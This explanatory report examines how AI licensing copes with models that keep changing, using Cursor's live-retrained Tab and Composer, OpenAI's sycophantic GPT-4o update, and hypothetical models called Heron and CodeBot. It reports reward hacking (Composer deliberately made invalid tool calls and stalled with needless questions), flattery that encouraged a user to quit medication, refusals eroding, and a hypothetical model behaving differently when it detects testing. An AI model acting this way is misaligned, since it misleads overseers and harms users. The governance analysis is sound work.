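# Continuous Training, Model Variants and the Problem of Approving a Fixed AI Model

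## What a license covers and how AI models change after it

A license is official permission to release or use something. Approval is a broader term for any official clearance, including a license. Companies need one or the other before they may sell a drug or run a nuclear plant. Typically, an applicant submits something, someone examines it, and an official decides whether to permit it. The permission then applies to the thing that passed. Proposals to license powerful AI models follow the same process and rest on the same assumption, that what people use afterwards is what passed.

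AI models don't fit this assumption well, because developers keep training them after release, put out new versions under the same name, and turn one model into several. How much of a problem this is depends on what changes.

### From training to release

A large AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights. A model often has billions of them, and together they determine what it does with any input. A training program sets the weights automatically by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring the errors and adjusting the weights a little.

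The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. In pre-training, the developer runs an immense collection of text, images or other material through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training follows and shapes the model's skills and behavior. It includes supervised fine-tuning, where the developer trains the model on chosen examples (radiology images, say), and reinforcement learning, where the program rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Much of what a safety examiner cares about, such as whether the model refuses to help with a crime, comes from post-training.

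During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at particular moments. There can be a great many of them. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) reports that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which releases its models together with the material behind them, published 267 checkpoints for one small model.

A released model is one of many closely related versions, most of which the public never sees. Ai2's later Olmo 3 family is an example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days of base training for the version with 32 billion weights. Late in that period, the team ran two training runs side by side, merged the results, and used evaluations to decide which checkpoints to keep. Post-training took about nine more days, partly because the team repeated each stage under different settings to find the best one.

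After picking a model, the developer freezes it, which means its weights no longer change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Testers examine the frozen model, and users then talk to a version that does not learn from their conversations. To improve the model, the developer trains a new version, tests it, and swaps it in. A government institute that tests the frozen model is therefore testing what the company intends to release, and its findings apply until the next update. The Initiative adds that outsiders can see little of how often those updates happen.

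However, companies usually ship a system, meaning one or more models plus the software around them. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. A license could cover either a model or a system, and that choice determines which later changes affect the license.

### What changes after release, and whether the weights do

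| Change | What someone does | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Further post-training | Continues training from the released checkpoint | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model on a narrower set of examples, often for one use | Yes |
| Adapter | Trains a small add-on set of weights that runs beside the original | The original file stays as it was, until someone merges the adapter into it |
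| Distillation | Trains a second, "student" model on the outputs of the first | The first model's do not; the student has its own |
| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models | Yes, the result is a new file |
| Compression | Stores each weight with less precision, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware | Yes |
| New system prompt | Rewrites the standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's message | No |
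| New tools | Connects the model to web search, a code interpreter, or software for planning and acting over many steps | No |
| Changed safeguards | Retrains the model's refusals, or adjusts a separate filter on what goes in and out | Yes for retraining, no for the filter |

A variant is a model made from another by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or changing its safeguards. A model's lineage is the record of which models it derives from and how. Developers may publish that record or keep it private, and reconstructing a missing one is a technical problem.

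A compressed AI model, unlike a zipped document, cannot be restored exactly. In the common 4-bit format, as described in *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the file stores a small integer code for each weight and a scale shared by a block of weights, so any precision finer than the available values is lost.

The rows marked "no" can matter as much as the others. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, collect cases where a system improves while its base model stays the same. One is Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger and became the first such agent to discover a software flaw unknown to the software's makers. In another case, researchers added no new tools but got a small Qwen3 model to perform about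 as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by spending more computation on each answer. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that most products built on top of a model do not produce such gains, and that ordinary tools and prompts leave the safety risks unchanged.

A developer can also make a model safer without changing its weights. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that its Mythos 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, it addressed the problem largely by updating the system prompt on its own chat site and deferred the training fix to future releases.

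### Continuous training, online learning, continual learning and memory

People loosely use several similar phrases for models that keep changing. For instance, *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) defines "continuous learning" as what most of the technical literature calls continual learning. The definitions below distinguish the cases.

Continuous training is repeated retraining that produces separate, identifiable versions. Even if new versions appear quickly, someone with access could in principle list them all. Online learning trains a model on signals from live use, such as whether a programmer accepted a suggestion, and quickly deploys the updated weights to users. The two overlap. For example, Cursor, a company that makes coding software, retrains its models on live use and still produces distinct versions.

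Continual learning is a more ambitious approach, in which a model keeps learning from its own use while retaining what it learned before. This is hard because neural networks tend to overwrite old abilities when they learn new material, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Goemans and colleagues give this as the reason current language models are largely static. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative likewise wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached the leading models. It pointed out that forgetting is also a safety problem, because a model's trained refusals are stored in the same weights as its other abilities and can be forgotten too.

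Memory features don't change a model's weights. When a chatbot recalls a user's name, software around the model looks up a stored note and adds it to the text that the model reads. If the note is wrong or harmful, someone can delete it, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove one bad habit from the weights. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) write that users expect an assistant to remember a preference tomorrow, reflect a changed policy next week, and retain the abilities that someone validated last month. They see no reason to meet all of these demands by changing weights.

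### What an approval needs

An approval needs an object that people can identify, evidence about that object, and a rule for when the evidence expires.

A model's name may not identify a fixed model. OpenAI offers software developers "chat-latest", a name that points to whatever model ChatGPT currently serves to its subscribers. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company moved the pointer to a new snapshot on August 6, 2026, and OpenAI moved it again on October 7. The company is open about this and steers business customers to other models, but an approval of "chat-latest" would not specify which model was approved.

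A hash identifies a model more reliably. It is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file gives a different string. Researchers who need others to repeat their work already use hashes. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) traces each open model it uses from the base model through the post-training steps to the finished model, and pins the checkpoints to their snapshot hashes. But computing a hash requires the file, so when a company keeps its weights private, outsiders have to take the company's word or get access to the weights.

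The evidence must then be about the specific model identified, which can be difficult to ensure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes snapshots taken at various points in training and a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Its results come from the final snapshots unless noted otherwise, but outside evaluators may test other iterations, some without harmlessness training. Testing a model that never refuses gives a better view of its capabilities, but someone then has to argue that the findings also apply to the released model.

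A re-evaluation trigger is a stated change that obliges a developer to test again or seek approval again. It might be a new training run, a date, or a certain amount of drift, which is the accumulated difference between the model now in use and the one last evaluated. In European law, a substantial modification is a change large enough to bring back the duties that apply to a new model or system. In American medical-device regulation, a predetermined change control plan lists later changes that need no new submission, and the regulator approves it together with the device. Developers can also commit themselves to a declared scope by stating in advance what an update is meant to change.

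### Three ways the object slips

Successive versions are the most familiar kind of model variant. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to make its answers easier to read and less given to long bullet lists, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The name stayed the same, so anyone who tracked the product only by name would have missed the change. Ai2, by contrast, continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days after releasing Olmo 3 and gave the result a new number, Olmo 3.1 Think. People can see from a new number that something changed, but not what. *Thomson* (2026) notes that when an existing checkpoint is trained further, an evaluation has to establish the difference from the starting point as well as the final ability. Without such a comparison, Abbas and colleagues warn, an update can silently change behavior that someone had already validated.

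When variants exist in parallel, there is no "latest" one to examine. From a single base, Ai2 made Olmo 3 Think, which reasons step by step before it answers, Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, and a set of research models it calls RL-Zero. Variants can also share identical weights, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 do. Fable is open to general users and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards in Mythos for people and organizations it has vetted. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) describes the difficulty for regulators. Two models from the same base will often behave alike, so fully testing both may be redundant, but some pairs will behave differently, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

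Separate copies of a model that each learn from different users are still mostly a future possibility. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After millions of interactions, CodeBot is clearly different from the model that testers evaluated, but it did not become a new version at any particular moment. If each customer had its own CodeBot to learn its coding conventions, then after half a year every customer would have a different model, and the original test report would describe none of them.

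### Same file, or same in the respects that mattered

In all of these cases, it is easy to confuse whether a model is the same file as the approved one with whether it is the same in the respects that mattered for approval. Comparing hashes settles the first question, but the second requires testing and some judgment about whether the tests would have caught a difference.

Liu and colleagues show that a running model's behavior can change while its released file stays the same. A 4-bit weight is a rounded number, so a running model can use a slightly different number that would round to the same code. They found a way to teach models new facts using only that leeway. Compressing the updated model again under the original scales gives back the released file, bit for bit. They write that the running model behaves differently from the released one, and they do not claim that the earlier validation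 transfers to it.

The size of a change to the file is also a poor guide to the size of its effect. In the same experiments, the team sometimes compressed an updated model afresh and issued a new file. Over five such events, scores on a set of standard tests fell by 0.80 points on average, and a version with 1.2% of its codes changed lost as much as one with 34.6% changed. These are five small losses in a team's own technical report, so they don't establish a general rule, but they give a reason to doubt that anyone can estimate a change in behavior by counting altered weights.

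Suppose a model called Heron was licensed on the basis of two findings. It refused every test request for help making a nerve agent, and it could not break into a practice computer network on its own.

The developer first adds a memory feature that stores each user's preferred units and date format. This doesn't change Heron's file, and both findings still hold, so a licensing office has little to do.

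Next the developer gives Heron a network scanner and software that lets ten copies of it divide up a job. Heron now gets into the practice network, but its file hasn't changed, so an inspector who compared hashes would find no difference.

The developer withdraws the tools and compresses Heron to 4 bits to save money, so the hash no longer matches. Testers repeat both examinations and get the same results as before. This suggests that Heron, though now a different file, has not changed in the respects that mattered.

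Finally, the developer fine-tunes the compressed Heron on conversations that users rated highly, which changes both the model file and what Heron refuses. In some of these conversations, chemistry teachers objected to a refusal with good reason and then got their answer. Heron learns to give people what they asked for when they object, and it begins to answer a few of the nerve-agent requests when the tester claims to be a teacher.

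Suppose the compression step also made Heron slightly worse at working out drug doses. The licensing office never assessed doses, so it would still consider Heron the same in every respect that mattered. A hospital that had been using Heron for prescriptions would have good reason to disagree.

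## Cursor's coding models, retrained while in use

Heron is fictional, but its last change, further training on sessions that users responded well to, resembles what Cursor does several times a day. Cursor trains two of the models in its code editor on how people use them. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole tasks by reading files, changing code and running commands.

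### Tab: accepted and rejected suggestions

Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Cursor Tab predicts what will come next. If its confidence is high enough, the editor displays the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, which gives Cursor a very large record of which suggestions programmers accepted and which they ignored.

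Wrong suggestions distract people, so Cursor wanted users to accept a larger share of the suggestions they saw. A separate filter can help with this. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had one that hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. Cursor instead used the reward to teach Tab itself when to show nothing.

Suppose the goal is to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Cursor could then assign a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

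0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A model that maximizes this reward will show nothing when the odds are worse than one in four, and nobody has to write that rule into the editor. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, and takes into account the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further ones elsewhere in the code.

To turn rewards into new weights, Cursor uses a policy gradient method ("policy" is the technical name for the model's way of choosing actions):

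∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the state of the user's code, a for what Tab does, π(a | s, θ) for the probability that Tab does it, R for the reward, and J(θ) for the average reward. The left side is the direction of change in the weights that raises the average reward fastest. The right side is an average that Cursor can estimate from real use. In the simple example, an accepted suggestion changes the weights to make that suggestion more likely, and a rejected one changes them to make it less likely, but only a third as strongly.

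The formula holds only if the suggestions came from the model that Cursor is updating. Each step changes the weights, so Cursor has to put the new model in front of users and collect fresh responses before it can properly take the next step. In September 2025 it took 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint and gather the data for the next one. Jain does not mention a test suite between one Tab checkpoint and the next.

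The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both percentages are relative to the old model, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected, which the reward encouraged.

A user's response is a fairly crude signal. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the loop, built into a different editor. That version counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer edits something else or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, so the model gets the same training signal from a slow reader as from a bad suggestion. Cursor may use a different rule.

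### Composer: a new checkpoint every five hours

Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments. It also trains the model on real sessions because, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (the fragments of words and code that a model reads and writes) from users' work with the current checkpoint. Cursor turns the users' responses into reward signals and uses them to update all of the model's weights. It then runs the new version through its test suites, including an internal benchmark called CursorBench, to look for significant regressions. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint in Auto, the setting that lets the company choose the model. The whole process takes about five hours.

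Cursor measured the gains on Composer 1.5 by A/B testing, in which some users get a new version while others keep the old one. Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor reported these figures itself, without margins of error. They measure only what its customers would notice, not whether the code is secure or how much Composer would help someone write malware.

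Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets a good reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally threw out any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because this avoided a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

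The second problem was subtler. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Some of those questions were presumably useful, since Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward countered this shift, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply without intervention. The team noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

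The engineers argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when their work isn't getting done. That seems right for the two cases they describe, but complaints wouldn't expose a habit that users like. If programmers were happy to receive code with a security hole that none of them spotted, they wouldn't complain and the reward would go up.

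### Choosing which checkpoint to ship

Later checkpoints aren't always better, so a developer needs some test for picking one. According to AI Engineer's notes on a 2025 talk by Cursor, users liked the speed of early prototypes of the first Composer but didn't find them capable enough for daily work. Cursor built a benchmark around its own code and waited for a checkpoint that its developers would choose every day. The model reached that standard through parallel tool calls and better search through the codebase.

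Nobody can run that kind of trial every five hours. In the live loop, Jackson and colleagues describe the check as a guard against a version that is worse than the previous one, so small losses could add up undetected. Suppose the tests can't reliably detect a loss of less than half a point, and each update lowers some skill by a tenth of a point. Every update could pass, and after 144 of them the skill would be down by 14.4 points. Real updates would raise the skill as well as lower it, and Cursor could also compare each checkpoint with a much older one, though its engineers don't mention doing so. An outside evaluator would want each checkpoint compared with the version it last examined.

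### A 30-day review of a five-hour model

At one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor could ship 144 in 30 days (720 hours ÷ 5). This is a maximum, because Cursor says it can ship "as often as" every five hours and some checkpoints presumably fail the tests. Tab's cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours would allow 360 to 480 in the same period.

If a government office took 30 days to review one Composer checkpoint, users could be 144 versions ahead by the time it finished. To review every checkpoint, it would need to run 144 reviews at once, most of them on checkpoints almost identical to the one before.

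The bigger problem is that waiting would break the training method. Composer, like Tab, learns best from responses to its current version. If each checkpoint had to wait 30 days before anyone could use it, Cursor could take about 12 steps a year on fresh data, instead of a possible 1,752. It could train on older data, but Jackson and colleagues say this makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. Requiring separate approval for every checkpoint would therefore come close to banning live training. That may be the right policy for some models, but legislators should understand this effect before adopting such a rule.

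An office could approve the retraining loop instead of a fixed model. The approval would cover what data goes in, how the reward works, and which tests a checkpoint has to pass, and a change to any of these would trigger re-evaluation. Cursor's engineers deliberately made both repairs to its reward, and the company could easily have reported them. But Composer picked up both bad habits while the loop stayed the same, so approval would also need some continuing check on behavior. An inspector would have to think of checking, for example, how often the model asks questions.

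Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 from the same openly published checkpoint, Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 rivals Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at software engineering for a fraction of the price. An official who approved Kimi K2.5 would therefore know little about what Cursor's training had added.

### Do large laboratories serve unfinished models?

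Jain wrote in 2025 that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid labelers and gave users new models only as named releases every few months. Alibaba has said that it serves models before they are finished. *The Tongyi Weekly* (2025), the newsletter of Alibaba's research group Tongyi Lab, announced that users could try Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview and praised its test scores "even at this intermediate stage". Alibaba Cloud later offered Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, which it described as "still under active development", and said it expected further gains in later versions.

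These previews are easier for a regulator to handle than Composer because each has its own name and the company tells customers that the model isn't final. The company doesn't claim in either announcement that the model learned from users' responses.

Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a post on a retailer's blog, describes weekly updates to xAI's Grok based on real-world use and quotes Elon Musk on major upgrades still arriving every week. A retailer is a poor authority on how xAI trains its models, so this weaker evidence is only a reason for caution about treating Alibaba as the sole case.

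### When each user's model is different

Apart from the A/B tests, Composer's checkpoints form a single sequence, so an inspector could at least ask for the latest one. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions tailored to particular organizations or kinds of work. They note that live training suits this well because the model learns from whichever group uses it.

Wilf-Townsend (2025), a law professor at Georgetown, argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that if models change with each person's use, there will be at least as many models as users. Rules that select models by the computing power used in training, as parts of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 do, would then work less well, because a model could gain abilities after its training compute was calculated. Audits before release would also miss these changes. A model might pick up knowledge relevant to biological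 weapons through ordinary work in a pharmaceutical company, or a user might unintentionally wear down its safeguards.

He also worries about liability. In his example, a developer takes care that its model doesn't discriminate by race, a software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent then uses it in ways that gradually make it discriminate. The agent caused the change but didn't know how to prevent it. Today the laboratories that understand the models best also control what they become, but if models learned from use, people who understand them less would shape them too.

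Cost may limit the number of models, at least at first. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* explains that a set of weights runs efficiently only when it serves thousands of requests at once. A large company could generate enough traffic for its own version, but private weights for one individual might be 100 or more times less efficient to run. Small adapters would avoid much of this inefficiency, if they turn out to be enough. The first models to diverge would therefore probably belong to companies, and a regulator might face thousands of them rather than hundreds of millions, which is still far too many to test one by one.

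### How an evaluation expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary assistant, CodeBot, to show how these conditions affect a test report. Before release, evaluators found that CodeBot refused to write malware, gave only limited help with known vulnerabilities, and wrote secure code by default. It then learned from its users for six months.

Some of those users were security researchers with good reasons to discuss vulnerabilities, and CodeBot became better at exploiting vulnerabilities. The Initiative calls this capability drift. CodeBot's refusals also weakened, much as Heron's did, because the users who objected to them were usually legitimate. CodeBot might also have learned to recognize the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and to answer them more cautiously than ordinary ones, in which case a new evaluation would measure only how it behaves during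 evaluations.

The CodeBot story is useful because nobody attacks CodeBot in it. The story is hypothetical, though, and the Initiative offers no experiment in which a deployed model went through the whole sequence. Composer's broken tool calls are a small real example of the same mechanism, since training led the model to exploit a weakness in Cursor's scoring without anyone intending it.

Testing more often doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model that learns from its interactions may learn from the tests too. The Initiative suggests four responses and says that none is fully developed. The first is a bound on drift, which would trigger re-evaluation once a model had moved too far from its evaluated state, though "too far" is hard to define. The second is mandatory logs of what a model learned from use. This looks easiest for a company like Cursor, which already has to collect the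 data, but logs mostly help after something has gone wrong. The third is to separate the parts of a model that learn from the parts that hold its safety training, but current models aren't built that way. The fourth is for regulators to certify models continuously, with a live view of their behavior, which would give officials far more access to companies than a single audit does.

The Initiative is most hopeful about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. If researchers knew which internal features produced refusals, they could check after every update whether those features had survived, and might see them weaken before the model's answers changed. But existing methods describe a fixed model, and nobody has mature tools for tracking features through training.

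### Testing the path a model takes

In May 2026, Fazl Barez, who wrote the CodeBot piece, co-authored a longer paper with Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. They argue that evaluators should study the "behavioural trajectories" of systems that keep learning, meaning how a system's abilities and tendencies change with experience.

They use "continual learning" broadly, for three kinds of adaptation. A system can respond to what came earlier in a conversation, with the effect ending when the session does. It can keep information between sessions in a memory store. Its parameters, such as its weights, can also change after release. They exclude ordinary new releases by a developer, which makes Composer a borderline case. Its weights change in response to use, but Cursor tests and ships each version.

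The broad definition matters for approvals because the first two kinds are already in everyday products. Pacchiardi and colleagues write a system's output as a draw from p(· | z, x), where x is the user's request and z is an internal state that can include past conversations, stored notes and weights. In a frozen system z never changes, so the same request always gets the same distribution of answers. Once z changes, a test result applies only to the value of z that was tested. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar point and recommends that providers report which configuration they evaluated, since memory settings and standing instructions can change what a fixed model does across sessions.

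Ideally, evaluators would test a system after every step, but this is infeasible when each user's copy changes frequently, so Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two tools. The first is a sandbox, where many copies of a system go through long series of interactions before release. Evaluators would write some of these interactions, simulated users would produce others, and some systems would choose their own next step. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch learning off, test the system, and switch it back on. This would show which states the system can reach and how often it reaches them. The second is a monitor, trained on the sandbox records, that uses a system's current state and upcoming inputs to predict how its behavior will change.

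Two features of learning systems could defeat this. One is mathematical chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. As with the weather, prediction then fails beyond a certain horizon even if the rules are known exactly. The other is that a system may have several attractors, which are states it settles toward depending on where it starts. Every sandbox run could settle toward a harmless state while a rare sequence of real inputs leads to a different one. With one or two runs, evaluators can prove that either problem exists but not that it is absent, and a deliberate attacker would be looking for exactly the sequence that the sandbox missed.

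According to the position paper, developers could design around these problems, for example by limiting how much experience a system accumulates, or by pausing and undoing its learning when the monitor loses confidence. The paper concedes that such measures are voluntary and leaves the link to regulation for later work. The sandbox and the monitor are still proposals, though some partial work exists. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, by Leshin, Shah and Timmis, scores changes in an agent's traits from the edits to its skill files, the texts that tell the agent how to act. They tested the method on only 68 pairs of files. It also needs text to compare, and nobody can read changes in weights that way.

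The proposal seems most useful now for systems with memory, which are already on sale and easier to reset between trials. Unlike repeated testing, the sandbox gives a licensing office a finding about how a system learns, and that finding still applies after the first update. But the office would have to accept a probability instead of the pass or fail it is used to.

### How far continual learning has come

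In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend qualified his argument by noting that continual learning might never arrive, or might arrive in benign ways, perhaps as little more than better memory. A year later, most products that companies sell as continual learning do leave the model's weights unchanged. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely treats continual learning as managing context, the text available to a model when it answers.

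This works only moderately well. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether systems built on leading models improve with experience, measuring learning separately from the ability a model already had. The systems often read too much into what they had just seen, or failed to reuse what they had learned. Leaving earlier work in the context worked better than the dedicated memory systems. *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026), which tests agents with frozen weights on long sequences of office tasks, still lists continual learning as a key challenge.

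*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) counts a gain as learning only if it survives delay and interference, can be revised when the world changes, and carries over to new tasks. Cursor's figures don't measure any of these. They show that a coding model improves with frequent retraining on live use, which is a narrower but commercially useful achievement.

In experiments, AI models have begun to change model weights themselves. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* reports on a blog post of November 2, 2026, by Rikiya Takehi of MIT and collaborators, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repaired much smaller models by editing their weights directly. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), Astra raised one model's score on a 500-problem math test from 7.9% to 48.1%. It changed only 0.016% of the weights, so an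 inspector who counted altered weights would have seen almost no change. Barez, who had no part in the work, thinks Astra could probably do this only because it had trained on earlier experiments by people.

Two weeks later, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other universities reported that an open model with 27 billion weights had edited its own weights. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen math problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In five of the eight sessions with an outside check before submission, the model withdrew its edit. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. The Rio Times found no independent replication. The loop takes a few hours on a single graphics chip, about as long as one of Cursor's cycles, and the researchers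 ask that a person approve every model it makes.

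## The GPT-4o update that changed behavior under the same name

Cursor's engineers count on users to complain when a model games its reward, but people have less reason to complain about a model that flatters them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version became sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. It also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. One person reported on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what went wrong.

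### How separate improvements produced a flatterer

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness. For each update, OpenAI repeats the post-training. Its engineers test many small training changes separately, combine them into one model, and evaluate that model before launch.

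The reinforcement learning uses several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal shapes the finished model. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data.

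Suppose a user says they want to quit their medication, and the model could give an honest answer or a flattering one. The main reward signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while the user-feedback signal scores them 0.3 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not disclose the real ones.) If user feedback makes up a tenth of the total, the honest answer scores 0.75 and the flattering one 0.54. If it makes up four tenths, the honest answer scores 0.60 and the flattering one 0.66. Changing the weight of user feedback therefore reverses which answer training favors, even though each signal's scores stay the same.

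*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, attributed the behavior to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In a second account, which it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Neither account includes an experiment that separates the effects of the changes. If the second explanation is right, an official who reviewed each change separately would have approved all of them and still got a sycophantic model.

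### The tests it passed

OpenAI reviewed the update. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions without users, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and OpenAI says the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, but a flattering model can cause harm without a malicious user.

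Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly name sycophancy as a problem. No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. The company was researching related subjects, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the process.

The company therefore had to weigh good scores and happy users against a few people's impressions. It launched the update and later called that the wrong decision.

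The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve. A high score could mean that the answers were better or that the model had learned to please users. Later research suggests that users have difficulty telling the difference. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study, published in *Science*, in which 2,400 participants preferred flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right.

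### The rollback and later updates

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the problem was clear from user feedback and internal signals. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce small updates too, and to explain their known limitations.

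OpenAI has changed its practice since then. On October 3, 2025, it updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published 24 days later, compares the updated model's safety results with those of the August 15 version. By August 2026, OpenAI was publishing such reports on the day of the update. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) also distinguishes "July" and "August" versions of the same models, because ChatGPT had switched to the August versions while Codex, the company's coding product, still used the July versions. The report for the next update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections on factual errors, mental health and deceiving users as well as misuse.

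These are real improvements, but OpenAI still chooses the tests and decides whether the results are good enough.

### Why a capability license would have stayed in force

If a government had licensed GPT-4o because the model could not give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, a trigger based on capability probably would not have reopened the license after this update. Such triggers make sense when a new version may be much better at hacking, but OpenAI described this update as a change to the model's personality. OpenAI published no capability scores for the update, so its effect on those abilities can only be inferred, but nothing in either account suggests that it made the model more dangerous.

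A rule that reopened the license whenever the weights changed would have triggered a review of the update. But if examiners had used OpenAI's own evaluations, they would have seen the same good results OpenAI did and renewed the license.

A behavior trigger would reopen an approval when a model starts acting differently, regardless of its capabilities. This would suit a case like GPT-4o, where people were exposed to harm because the model encouraged them rather than because it knew more. But someone has to decide in advance which behaviors to measure, and OpenAI's release process had no measure for sycophancy.

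One way to reduce this problem is to add a trigger that doesn't depend on a score. A license could require developers to report any serious doubts raised by their own testers, or to release each update to a small share of users and wait several days before expanding the release. The first rule might have alerted an official to the testers' unease. The second might have limited the damage, although the users in OpenAI's A/B test noticed nothing wrong. Both rules would also delay many harmless updates.

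### What a behavior trigger would do with a later update

An update from October 29, 2026 shows how a behavior trigger might work once the measures exist. OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) gives scores from OpenAI's report on the change:

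| Test | October 7 version | October 29 version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health questions) | 50.4 | 48.2 | −2.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 | −4.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 | −1.7 |
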